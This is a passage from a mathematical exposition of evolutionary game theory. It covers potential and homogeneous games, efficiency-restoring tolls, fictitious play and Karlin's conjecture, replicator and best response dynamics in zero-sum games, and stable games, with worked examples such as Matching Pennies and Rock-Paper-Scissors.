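Sandholm identified a subclass of potential games in which average payoffs always rise. These games are homogeneous of degree k > −1, meaning that multiplying the number of agents on every strategy by t multiplies all payoffs by tᵏ. Adding an agent who plays strategy i changes the total payoff by that agent's own payoff, Fᵢ, plus the effect on everyone else, Σⱼ xⱼ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ. By externality symmetry, the second term equals Σⱼ xⱼ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which is kFᵢ by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The total effect is therefore (k + 1)Fᵢ, so the total payoff is k + 1 times the potential.

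Matching with common payoffs in one population is homogeneous of degree 1. A congestion game is also homogeneous if every road's delay has the form a·u^η with the same exponent η, though the constant a may vary between roads. Suppose one road takes u hours when a share u of drivers uses it, and another takes 2u hours. These payoffs are those of the 1–2 coordination game with the signs reversed, so the potential's sign is reversed too. Its unique maximum is now the state with two thirds of drivers on the first road, where every driver takes 40 minutes and no other allocation gives a lower average delay.

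Homogeneity ensures only that stable states are locally efficient. The 1–2 coordination game, for example, is homogeneous but still has an inferior stable equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique, as in the road example, it is also globally efficient.

The proportion no longer holds after a small change to the roads. Suppose the first road takes an hour whatever the traffic, and the second takes u hours when a share u of drivers uses it. The first delay is of degree 0 and the second of degree 1. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone ends up on it and travels for an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. The ratio of the two averages is 4/3, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio is never higher in any congestion game whose delays increase linearly, with or without a fixed part.

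### Prices that create a potential

The efficiency result suggested a policy to Sandholm. If agents' effects on others are out of proportion to their own payoffs, a planner can charge for those effects. In the 2015 chapter, Sandholm starts from an arbitrary population game F, which need not have a potential, and adds to each strategy's payoff the term

Σⱼ xⱼ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ,

a subsidy if positive and a tax if negative. The new payoff to strategy i is the partial derivative of the average payoff in the original game. The game with prices is therefore a potential game, its potential is that average payoff, and every dynamic with positive correlation now improves the social outcome.

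For a road, the charge is the traffic u times the slope of the delay, u·c′(u). On the second road in the last example, this is a toll worth u hours. When everyone uses that road, the drive and toll together are equivalent to two hours, against one on the alternative, so drivers start to leave. They stop when half remain, each with a half-hour drive and a toll worth another half hour. The planner only has to adjust the toll as traffic changes, without working out the efficient allocation in advance or assigning drivers to roads.

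Prices work equally well on the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 2). The payoffs with prices come from the matrix plus its transpose, which has rows (8, 3) and (3, 4). If x is the share of the population playing the first strategy, the boundary between the two basins moves from x = 2/3 to x = 1/6. The share of starting states that lead to the equilibrium with payoff 4 therefore grows from one third to five sixths, while the remaining sixth still lead to the worse equilibrium. In the 1–2 coordination game, the charge doubles every payoff, so the basins don't change. These prices lead a population to a local maximum of average payoff, and a planner who wants the global maximum needs something more.

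In the extreme case of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the average payoff is always zero, so the prices exactly cancel every payoff and agents have no reason to switch strategies.

### Fictitious play

The convergence results above concern large populations, but a parallel result applies to a few players who learn from experience. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a method for solving zero-sum games, each player tracks how often the others have used each strategy and chooses a best response to these frequencies. After t rounds, a new observation moves the frequencies 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the latest choice. Apart from the shrinking steps, this is the best response dynamic with the players' beliefs in place of population shares.

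A game has the fictitious play property if the frequencies of past play always approach the set of Nash equilibria. Shapley showed in 1964 that some games lack it. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that every game with identical interests has it. They define these as games whose best responses, including those to mixed strategies, coincide with those of some game in which everyone receives the same payoff. All finite potential games meet this condition, since replacing each player's payoff with the potential V does not change any best response.

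As in the population results, the limit may be an undesirable equilibrium, and the players may never coordinate even though their frequencies converge. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same option, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 begins with half an imaginary observation of player 2 choosing A, and player 2 begins with half an imaginary observation of player 1 choosing B. In the first round, player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. Each then has one real observation that outweighs the imaginary half, so both switch, and they keep switching and missing each other in every later round. The frequencies converge to one half for each option. This is a Nash equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1/2, but the players earn 0 in every round.

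## Zero-sum games: cycles, averages and convergence

In a potential game, the choice among dynamics with positive correlation can affect which equilibrium the population reaches but not whether it settles down, whereas in a zero-sum game the choice of dynamic determines that too. From the same starting point in Matching Pennies, the replicator dynamic circles for ever on a closed curve, the best response dynamic spirals in to the equilibrium, and a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamic spirals outwards. Under the best response dynamic, the state converges at a known rate. Under the replicator dynamic, a certain quantity stays constant, and only the average of the states over time converges.

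### Which games count as zero-sum

In a two-population zero-sum game, a matrix A contains the first player's payoffs, and the second player's payoffs are their negatives. If x and y are the states of the two populations, the payoff vectors are Ay for the first and −A'x for the second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value c. The first player has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least c, and the second player has one that holds the first player's average payoff to at most c. The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of such strategies.

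In a zero-sum game played within a single population, matched agents share the same payoff matrix A, so what strategy i earns against j is what j loses against i. The matrix is therefore skew-symmetric (Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, with zeros on the diagonal), as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the value of the game is zero.

Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix A changes no incentives, so Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, call a symmetric game zero-sum if its matrix is skew-symmetric up to such constants. A Prisoner's Dilemma with rows (4, 0) and (5, 1) is zero-sum in this sense, because subtracting 4 from the first column and 1 from the second leaves (0, −1) and (1, 0). For two populations, Hofbauer and Sigmund's textbook defines a broader class, rescaled zero-sum games, in which the second player's payoffs are a fixed negative multiple of the first player's,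 again up to constants that affect no incentives. An example is Matching Pennies where player 2 wins 3 when player 1 loses 1, and loses 3 when player 1 wins 1.

### What stays constant under the replicator dynamic

In Matching Pennies, let x be the share of the first population that plays heads and y the share of the second. The first population wants to match, so heads earns it 2y − 1 and tails 1 − 2y, a difference of 2(2y − 1). For the second population, which wants to mismatch, the difference is 2(1 − 2x). The replicator dynamic is therefore

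ẋ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),  ẏ = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)ẋ/[x(1 − x)] = 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1). The logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the rate 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x), which is exactly the opposite. The product

x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

therefore never changes. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium, where both populations split evenly, and 0 on the boundary. Each value in between corresponds to a closed curve around the equilibrium.

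Suppose 80 per cent of the first population and half of the second play heads, so that x(1 − x)y(1 − y) = 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Since this product stays constant, y(1 − y) must be 0.16 whenever the first population splits evenly, so y is then either 0.2 or 0.8. The state (x, y) goes from (0.8, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), and back to (0.8, 0.5). Positive correlation holds throughout the cycle because each population always moves towards its better strategy, but its movement eventually changes which strategy is better for the other. If player 2's stakes are three times as high, the same calculation shows that [x(1 − x)]³y(1 − y) stays constant.

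In Rock-Paper-Scissors, let r, p and s be the shares of the three strategies. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to that strategy's excess payoff. These payoffs are s − p, r − s and p − r, which sum to zero, so the product rps is constant. A population that starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) keeps rps = 0.018. It passes through (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) on each circuit, and every share swings between about 8.6 and 67.3 per cent.

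For the general result, suppose a two-population game has an equilibrium (z, w) in which all strategies are in use. Weight the logarithm of each share by the equilibrium share, and add up:

Σᵢ zᵢ ln xᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼ ln yⱼ.

The sum Σ zᵢ ln xᵢ + Σ wⱼ ln yⱼ changes at the rate (z'Ay − x'Ay) + (x'Ay − x'Aw) = z'Ay − x'Aw. Because the opponents of z use all their strategies in equilibrium, all those strategies do equally well against z, and z'Ay equals the value c for any y. In the same way x'Aw = c for any x, so the rate is zero. The sum equals a constant minus the relative entropy of the equilibrium with respect to the current state, Σ zᵢ ln(zᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ/yⱼ). Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they coincide. Under the replicator dynamic, the population therefore always stays at the same distance from equilibrium, as measured by relative entropy.

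If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the argument gives an inequality. For example, we can add a fourth strategy to Rock-Paper-Scissors that earns 2 against Rock and loses 2 to both Paper and Scissors. The only equilibrium still gives one third to each of the original strategies, and the fourth strategy earns −2/3 against it. If x₄ is the fourth strategy's share, then ⅓ ln(rps) now rises at the rate ⅔x₄. It can't rise above its value at the equilibrium, so the integral of x₄ over all time is finite. The fourth strategy therefore dies out, while the other three keep cycling.

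Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, describe this as the general pattern, where the dynamic eliminates some strategies and then orbits among the rest. They write that a game without a fully mixed equilibrium has a dominated strategy, which is not always true if "dominated" has its usual meaning. The fourth strategy here is the best reply to Rock, so nothing dominates it, and its share grows whenever Rock is common enough.

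### Preserved volume and the Hamiltonian view

A second property of the replicator dynamic concerns whole sets of starting points. In Matching Pennies, replace the shares by their log-odds, a = ln(x/(1 − x)) and b = ln(y/(1 − y)). The equations become

ȧ = 2(2y − 1),  ḃ = 2(1 − 2x).

The speed of a depends only on b, and the speed of b only on a, so a patch of starting points in the (a, b) plane changes shape as it moves but keeps the same area. The area stays the same in every two-population game because a population's payoffs do not depend on its own composition. With more than two strategies, the coordinates are the logarithms of the ratios between shares. *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (2014) credits the discovery to Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin.

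In the original coordinates, this amounts to a change of speed. Dividing the velocity at every state by the product of all the shares gives a flow that follows the same curves at a different pace and preserves ordinary volume. In Matching Pennies, the new ẋ is 2(2y − 1)/[y(1 − y)], which does not depend on x, and the new ẏ does not depend on y.

It follows that in a two-population game, no state in which all strategies are in use can be asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, since the volume of a small set of states around it would have to shrink to zero. Populations can still converge to a corner, because there the log-odds go to infinity and a set of states can stretch without limit. This is how populations with common interests settle on one strategy each.

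Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, compared such systems with Hamiltonian ones, the equations of mechanics without friction. In a Hamiltonian system, variables come in pairs, like position and momentum, and a single energy function H generates the motion of both. For Matching Pennies, take

H = −2 ln[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)].

Since d ln[y(1 − y)]/db = 1 − 2y, the derivative of H with respect to b is 2(2y − 1), which is ȧ, and the derivative with respect to a is −ḃ. These are Hamilton's equations, with the first population's log-odds as position, the second's as momentum, and the conserved quantity H as energy. According to *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*, Hofbauer proved that the dynamic is Hamiltonian for every rescaled zero-sum or rescaled partnership game with an interior equilibrium.

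The partnership case shows that a Hamiltonian system need not cycle. If both populations win when the coins match, the ratio of x(1 − x) to y(1 − y) stays constant along each solution, and almost all solutions lead to a corner where everybody plays heads or everybody plays tails.

A single population playing a skew-symmetric game also has a Hamiltonian description. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues build it from a game in which strategies are points in a plane and the payoff of one against another is the signed area of the parallelogram they span with the origin. Rock, Paper and Scissors are the corners of an equilateral triangle in one such plane. Larger games may need several planes, and the replicator dynamic then behaves like several coupled oscillators.

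With several oscillators, the orbits generally don't close up, but almost every solution returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence. Poincaré's argument requires a flow that preserves volume and stays in a region of finite volume. The images of a small patch of starting states after one unit of time, two units, and so on all have the same volume, so they cannot all fit into the region without overlapping. If the images after 5 and 12 units overlap, running both back by 5 units shows that the image after 7 units overlaps the original patch. The constant relative entropy keeps every share above some positive level, which confines each solution to a region of finite volume. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) extends recurrence to games outside the zero-sum class.

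### Why the averages converge

While the state circles, its average over time approaches equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, integrating the growth rate of xᵢ from 0 to T and dividing by T gives

(1/T) ln[xᵢ(T)/xᵢ(0)] = (Ax̄)ᵢ,

where x̄ is the average state up to T. The share stays between fixed positive bounds, so the left side goes to zero. All three strategies then earn zero against x̄ in the limit, which is possible only at the centre. On the orbit through (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the logarithm is never larger than about 2.06 in absolute value. After 100 units of time, the average shares therefore differ from one another by at most 0.021.

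The argument still works if strategies die out, with one small change. Since ln xᵢ(T) cannot be positive, strategy i's payoff against the average state is at most −ln xᵢ(0)/T. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so no strategy earns a positive payoff against a limit point of x̄. A symmetric zero-sum game has value zero, so every such limit point is an equilibrium. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves this with relative entropy. With two populations, the same argument bounds each side's best gain against the other's average, and the two bounds are added. If the populations have m and n strategies and start from even splits, the averages miss equilibrium by at most (ln m + ln n)/T in payoff terms. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends the convergence of averages from the replicator dynamic to a family of rules that turn cumulative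 payoffs into mixed strategies.

A convergent average is useful for computing an equilibrium, because one can simulate the dynamic and then take the average. It is less useful to a biologist who observes a real population on one date, since that observation is a single point on the orbit and may be far from equilibrium. Averaging would require a long record, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that long records are expensive.

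Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, explain why the averages behave as they do. If a population starts from an even split and follows the replicator dynamic, the share of strategy i at time t is proportional to exp(tŪᵢ), where Ūᵢ is the average payoff that i would have earned so far. This is the logit rule, with past average payoffs in place of current ones and a noise level of 1/t. If the average payoffs of three strategies are 0.1, 0 and −0.1 at time 10, their shares are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. At time 100, the same averages would give the first strategy a share of more than 99.99 per cent. The current state is an approximate best reply to the average of past play, and the approximation improves with time.

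The time average X moves towards the current state x at the rate Ẋ = (x − X)/t. Since x is nearly a best reply to X, the average nearly follows the best response dynamic, slowed by the factor 1/t. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat conclude that the limit points of X lie in the global attractor of the best response dynamic, the largest set that the dynamic maps onto itself. In a two-player zero-sum game this is the set of Nash equilibria. But x never settles, because the differences between average payoffs shrink like 1/t, at the same rate as the noise, so the exponents tŪᵢ keep fluctuating by about the same amount.

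The link between the replicator dynamic's time averages and the best response dynamic does not guarantee convergence in other games. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, the best response dynamic has two limit sets, the centre and a triangle around which it cycles forever. The replicator dynamic's time averages may then approach the triangle and keep moving.

### The best response dynamic converges

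Under the best response dynamic, convergence in zero-sum games follows from a short calculation. Define the gap at (x, y) as

W = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (A'x)ⱼ.

The first term is the first player's payoff from a best reply to y, and the second is the first player's payoff when the opponent plays a best reply to x. W is therefore the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best replies, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria.

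Let α and β be the best replies towards which the two populations are moving, so that ẋ = α − x and ẏ = β − y. As y changes, so may the best reply to it, but a small change in the best reply has no first-order effect on the maximum payoff. The first term of W therefore changes at the rate α'Aẏ and the second at the rate ẋ'Aβ, and

Ẇ = α'A(β − y) − (α − x)'Aβ = −α'Ay + x'Aβ = −W.

The terms in α'Aβ cancel, leaving minus the gap. Hence W(t) = e⁻ᵗW(0) for every matrix and starting point. Hofbauer proved this in an unpublished paper of 1995 and Christopher Harris in an article of 1998, and Brown had a version much earlier. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, extended it to games in which each player chooses from a continuum of strategies and the payoff is concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's. In these games the gap falls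 at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. Their proof does not assume that the game has a value, so it also proves the minimax theorem.

In Matching Pennies, the gap is |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|. The table shows the two dynamics from (0.8, 0.5) through one full circuit.

| Quarter turns completed | Replicator: state | Gap | Best response: state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.600 | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.600 |
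| 1 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.600 | (0.50, 0.31) | 0.375 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.600 | (0.36, 0.50) | 0.273 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.600 | (0.50, 0.61) | 0.214 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.600 | (0.59, 0.50) | 0.176 |

The best response gaps are 3/5, 3/8, 3/11, 3/14 and 3/17, so each quarter turn raises the reciprocal of the gap by 1. The turns take less and less time, from ln(8/5) = 0.47 units for the first to ln(17/14) = 0.19 for the fourth.

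*Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020) extends the result to games that move between several states, depending on what the players do, with different payoffs in each. The players adjust their strategies at a constant rate but revise their estimates of each state's value more and more slowly. The estimates hardly move while the strategies approach equilibrium, so the argument above applies almost unchanged, and the estimates converge to the true values at a rate of 1/t.

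### Fictitious play and Karlin's conjecture

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every zero-sum game these frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The best response dynamic gives a simpler proof and, for a continuous-time version of fictitious play, a rate of convergence.

In continuous-time fictitious play, the frequencies X and Y satisfy Ẋ = (α − X)/t and Ẏ = (β − Y)/t, where α and β are best replies to Y and X. Substituting s = ln t removes the factor 1/t and gives the best response dynamic. The gap shrinks in proportion to e⁻ˢ, which equals 1/t. Hofbauer and Sorin show that discrete-time fictitious play follows the continuous solution ever more closely as its steps shrink, so it must converge too. The players' average payoffs also converge to the value of the game, whereas in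 a coordination game they can stay below the equilibrium payoff.

The approximation does not preserve the 1/T rate. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the path in Rock-Paper-Scissors when both players start with Rock and break ties in favour of Rock, then Paper. They play Rock once, Paper 3 times, Scissors 5 times, Rock 7 times, and so on. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280 for Rock, 300 for Paper and 320 for Scissors, and the gap is 2 × 20/900 = 0.044. After 90,000 rounds, the counts are 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200, and the gap is 0.0044. The gap shrinks only tenfold over a hundred times as many rounds, which is a rate of t^(−1/2).

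The gap is large because players react late. In a symmetric game in which both players make the same choices, the gap is twice the largest cumulative payoff, divided by t. In continuous time, the largest cumulative payoff stays constant. In discrete time, a player switches only after another strategy has overtaken the current one, which can raise the maximum slightly at each switch. After j runs of a single strategy, j² rounds have passed and the maximum has grown in proportion to j, so the gap is of order j/j² = t^(−1/2).

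Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play achieves this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof gives a much weaker general bound, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n strategies. In 2014, Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture. They used a game in which player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2's choice among n strategies and 0 otherwise. Breaking ties between best replies in the worst possible way slowed convergence to t^(−1/n). With a fixed rule for ties, fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in these games. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that Karlin's rate also holds for a family of games that generalizes Rock-Paper-Scissors, as long as both players start the same way.

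Wang then refuted the conjecture without relying on ties, using a game with ten strategies per player in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three linked copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next, and the links between the copies cancel earlier progress. The tenth strategy is played only in the first round, where it sets up starting payoffs that prevent ties later on.

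In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no positive exponent holds for every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). They have checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The construction starts with Rock-Paper-Scissors and repeatedly enlarges the game. Each enlargement adds 2k + 3 strategies, most of which reset the relative payoffs in the old game, so that a long stretch of the old path can repeat at a higher level of cumulative payoff. For k = 8, the game has 76 strategies per player, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. It is not known which games obey Karlin's rate, or how slow fictitious play can be with n strategies. The new games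 give an exponent of about 1/√n, while the known upper bound allows one of order 1/n.

The frequencies can also converge to the set of equilibria without settling at a point. Suppose player 1's payoffs have the rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4). Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is the third column, and player 1 may put any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first row. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that player 1's frequencies keep moving in games of this type if they start outside the equilibrium set, however the players break ties. While player 1's frequencies are inside the set, player 2 chooses the third column, which gives both rows the same payoff. The row with the higher total payoff against player 2's past play therefore stays ahead, and player 1 repeats it until the frequencies leave the set.

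### Discrete steps that spiral outwards

Fictitious play approximates a convergent dynamic with shrinking steps, so its errors fade. A discrete version of the replicator dynamic lacks these properties, so its errors need not fade. Under the exponential weights rule, a player adds up the payoffs that each strategy would have earned, multiplies the totals by a fixed step size η, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the results. As η becomes small, the rule approaches the replicator dynamic.

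In Matching Pennies, each round changes the log-odds a by 2η(2y − 1) and b by 2η(1 − 2x). Each step is therefore a straight line in (a, b), tangent to the closed curve that the continuous motion follows through the current point. The energy H is strictly convex in a and b, so the step always ends outside that curve. H therefore rises in every round, and the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls. With η = 0.5 and a start at (0.8, 0.5), the product goes from 0.0400 to 0.0366 and then to 0.0334.

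A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes the same repulsion for a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. The time averages still come close to equilibrium, and a small enough step size makes the error as small as one likes. Legacci and colleagues mention an "optimistic" version of exponential weights that converges at a geometric rate in zero-sum games if the players observe payoffs perfectly, but diverges if they don't.

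### More than two players

Many of these results depend on having exactly two players. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, extend the convergence of fictitious play to networks in which each player plays a two-person game with each neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them. The payoffs of all players must add up to zero, but the individual games need not be zero-sum. Continuous-time fictitious play then converges to the set of Nash equilibria at the rate 1/T, regardless of the size of the network, and the discrete-time version also converges.

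The reason is the same as for two players. Let W be the sum, over all players, of the payoff each could earn with a best reply to the current state. Since actual payoffs add up to zero, W is also the total that players could gain by switching. Each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve just one neighbour. So when all players move towards their best replies, W changes at the rate (total payoff if everyone played those best replies) − W. The first term is zero because the game is zero-sum, so Ẇ = −W again.

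Ewerhart and Valkanova also show that zero-sum games with three or more players need not have the fictitious play property if they lack this network structure. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has only one strategy and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. This leaves the first two players' incentives unchanged, so Shapley's 1964 example, in which fictitious play cycles forever, becomes a three-player zero-sum game that still cycles. The proof for networks does not cover this case, because the third player's payoff depends on the combination of the other two players' choices and generally does not split into one term for each.

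Under the replicator dynamic with two players, the time average of a periodic solution in which all strategies are in use is always an equilibrium, whether or not the game is zero-sum. This can fail with three players, because a payoff may then depend on the product of two opponents' shares, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat cite a three-player counterexample by Manfred Plank.

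## Stable games: the class that contains zero-sum games and concave potential games

Zero-sum games and potential games with a concave potential satisfy the same inequality about how payoffs respond when the population changes, even though a zero-sum game like Rock-Paper-Scissors has no potential. Hofbauer and Sandholm used this inequality to define a wider class, stable games.

### The inequality

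A population game F is stable if

(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

The first factor lists the changes in the strategies' shares, and the second lists the changes in their payoffs. So, on balance, the payoffs of strategies that gain users cannot rise relative to the payoffs of strategies that lose users. The game is strictly stable if the product is negative whenever x and y differ, and null stable if it is always zero.

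With two strategies, the product is the change in one strategy's share times the change in its payoff lead over the other. In the one-population Hawk-Dove game, Hawk's lead is 1 − 2h when a share h plays Hawk. Going from 20 to 80 per cent Hawks lowers the lead from 0.6 to −0.6, so the product is 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.72. In general, the product is −2 times the square of the change in h, so the game is strictly stable.

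In the 1–2 coordination game, strategy 1's lead is 3x − 2. The same shift, from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8, raises the lead from −1.4 to 0.4. The change in x times the change in the lead is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, which is positive, so the game is not stable. Its potential is convex. Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, draw the payoff vectors of both games. In Hawk-Dove they point inwards, towards the mixed equilibrium, and in the coordination game they point outwards, towards the corners.

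If payoffs are differentiable, one can test small changes only. Let DF(x) be the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The game is stable if and only if

z'DF(x)z ≤ 0

at every state x, for every vector z whose entries sum to zero within each population. Such a z moves agents between strategies without changing the size of any population. To derive this test from the definition, set y = x + εz, divide by ε² and let ε go to zero. For the converse, add up the derivatives along the straight line from x to y. With random matching, DF is the matrix A at every state, so a single check is enough.

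Hofbauer and Sandholm call the derivative condition "self-defeating externalities". Suppose a few agents switch from strategy i to strategy j. If the switch raises the payoff to j, it must raise the payoff to i at least as much.

Checking pairs of strategies is not enough to show that a game is stable. In the game whose payoff matrix has rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 5, 0), any switch between two strategies lowers the payoff to the new one relative to the old. But if agents leave strategy 1 in equal numbers for 2 and 3, the three payoffs rise in the ratio 2:3:3. The strategies they join gain more than the one they leave, so the game is not stable.

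### Why both classes belong

Zero-sum games are null stable. In a symmetric zero-sum game, A' = −A. The number z'Az equals its transpose z'A'z, so z'Az = −z'Az = 0. With two populations and payoffs Ay and −A'x, a displacement (u, v) gives u'Av − v'A'u, which is also zero. Adding a constant to a column of A does not change z'Az, because the entries of z sum to zero.

If F has a potential f, then F and the gradient of f differ only by constants that y − x cancels, so

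(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) = (y − x)'(∇f(y) − ∇f(x)).

The right side is the slope of f at y minus its slope at x, both measured along the line from x to y. If the potential f is concave, the slope cannot increase along the line, so the game is stable. The converse also holds.

A potential requires exact equalities between derivatives, which a small change in payoffs usually destroys. Strict stability is an inequality and survives small changes. Michael Smith and Stella Dafermos used this fact around 1980 to model traffic in which drivers on different routes affect one another unequally. Suppose three roads each take u hours when a share u of drivers uses them. Suppose also that traffic spills over from road 1 to road 2, from road 2 to road 3 and from road 3 to road 1, adding k hours per unit of traffic on the first road of each pair. The payoff to road 2 is then −(x₂ + kx₁). For any k above zero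 the game has no potential, because the effects run one way. Yet

z'DF(x)z = −(1 − k/2)(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²),

so the game is strictly stable as long as k is below 2.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also give a quicker test that does not involve z. A game is stable if, for every strategy, the harm its users do to one another is at least as large as the effects between that strategy and all others, averaged over the two directions. For the three roads this means k ≤ 1, so the test misses the stable games with k between 1 and 2.

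### Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal stakes

Let a win earn w and a loss cost l, so that A has the rows (0, −l, w), (w, 0, −l) and (−l, w, 0). The only equilibrium is the centre of the simplex, whatever w and l are. Since z'Az = ½z'(A + A')z, only the symmetric matrix A + A' matters, and it has zeros on the diagonal and w − l everywhere else. One of its eigenvectors is (1, 1, 1), which would change the size of the population and is therefore irrelevant. Every z with entries summing to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −(w − l), which gives

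z'Az = −½(w − l)(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²).

The game is strictly stable if w exceeds l ("good" Rock-Paper-Scissors), null stable if they are equal, and not stable if l exceeds w ("bad" Rock-Paper-Scissors). This is because when agents switch from Paper to Rock, Rock meets fewer Papers and its payoff rises by l per unit moved, while Paper meets more Rocks and its payoff rises by w. Paper, the abandoned strategy, therefore gains more than Rock exactly when w exceeds l.

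Laboratory play only partly reflects the distinction between stable and unstable games. In the continuous-time experiment reported in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, subjects kept cycling in both stable and unstable versions of the game, but the cycles were consistently larger in the unstable ones.

### Evolutionarily stable states and wars of attrition

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in 1973 to describe a population that mutants cannot invade. In a matching game with matrix A, a state x is evolutionarily stable if no state y earns more against x than x does, and if, whenever a different state y earns as much against x as x does, x earns more against y than y earns against itself (x'Ay > y'Ay).

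If x is such a state and uses every strategy, then every y earns the same against x, and (x − y)'Ax = 0. The second condition therefore applies to all y and gives (x − y)'Ay > 0. Subtracting,

(x − y)'A(x − y) < 0.

Because x lies in the interior of the simplex, every vector z whose entries sum to zero is a multiple of some x − y, so the game is strictly stable. Examples of such an x are the even mix in Hawk-Dove and the centre of good Rock-Paper-Scissors. If the second condition has a weak inequality instead, x is only neutrally stable, like the centre of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the same argument shows that the game is stable.

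The argument fails for states on the boundary. Both corners of the 1–2 coordination game are evolutionarily stable, but each resists invasions only up to a certain size. Sandholm uses an equivalent definition that makes this limit explicit and also covers non-linear payoffs. Under this definition, x is evolutionarily stable if (y − x)'F(y) < 0 for every other state y close enough to x. In a strictly stable game, the equilibrium satisfies this inequality for every other state y.

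Wars of attrition are a less obvious case. Two contestants wait for a prize worth v, and each strategy is a time at which to give up. Waiting until time i costs cᵢ, and these costs do not fall as i rises. If one contestant gives up at time i and the other would have stayed longer, the first earns −cᵢ and the second v − cᵢ. If both give up at i, each earns v/2 − cᵢ. In every match the two payoffs thus add up to v minus twice the cost of the shorter wait. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Online Appendix to "Stable Games and their Dynamics"*, derive from this that

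z'Az = −Σₖ (cₖ − cₖ₋₁)(zₖ + … + zₙ)²,

where k runs from 2 to n. The sum in the second bracket is the change in the share of agents prepared to wait until time k or longer. No term can be positive, so the game is stable whatever the prize is worth, and if each further wait costs something extra, it is strictly stable. For v = 2 and costs 0, 1 and 2, the payoff rows are (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (2, 1, −1). In the only equilibrium, half the population gives up at once and half waits to the end, and all three strategies earn ½.

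The result applies when there are finitely many waiting times. Anderson, Sojoudi and Arcak's *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* describes a war of attrition with a continuum of waiting times in which play does not converge to equilibrium, although it does converge in the finite approximations.

### The shape of the equilibrium set

Let x be a Nash equilibrium of a stable game and y any other state. By the definition of equilibrium, (y − x)'F(x) ≤ 0. Adding the stability inequality gives

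(y − x)'F(y) ≤ 0.

The payoff vector at y therefore makes an acute or right angle with the direction from y to any equilibrium x, so it never points away from an equilibrium.

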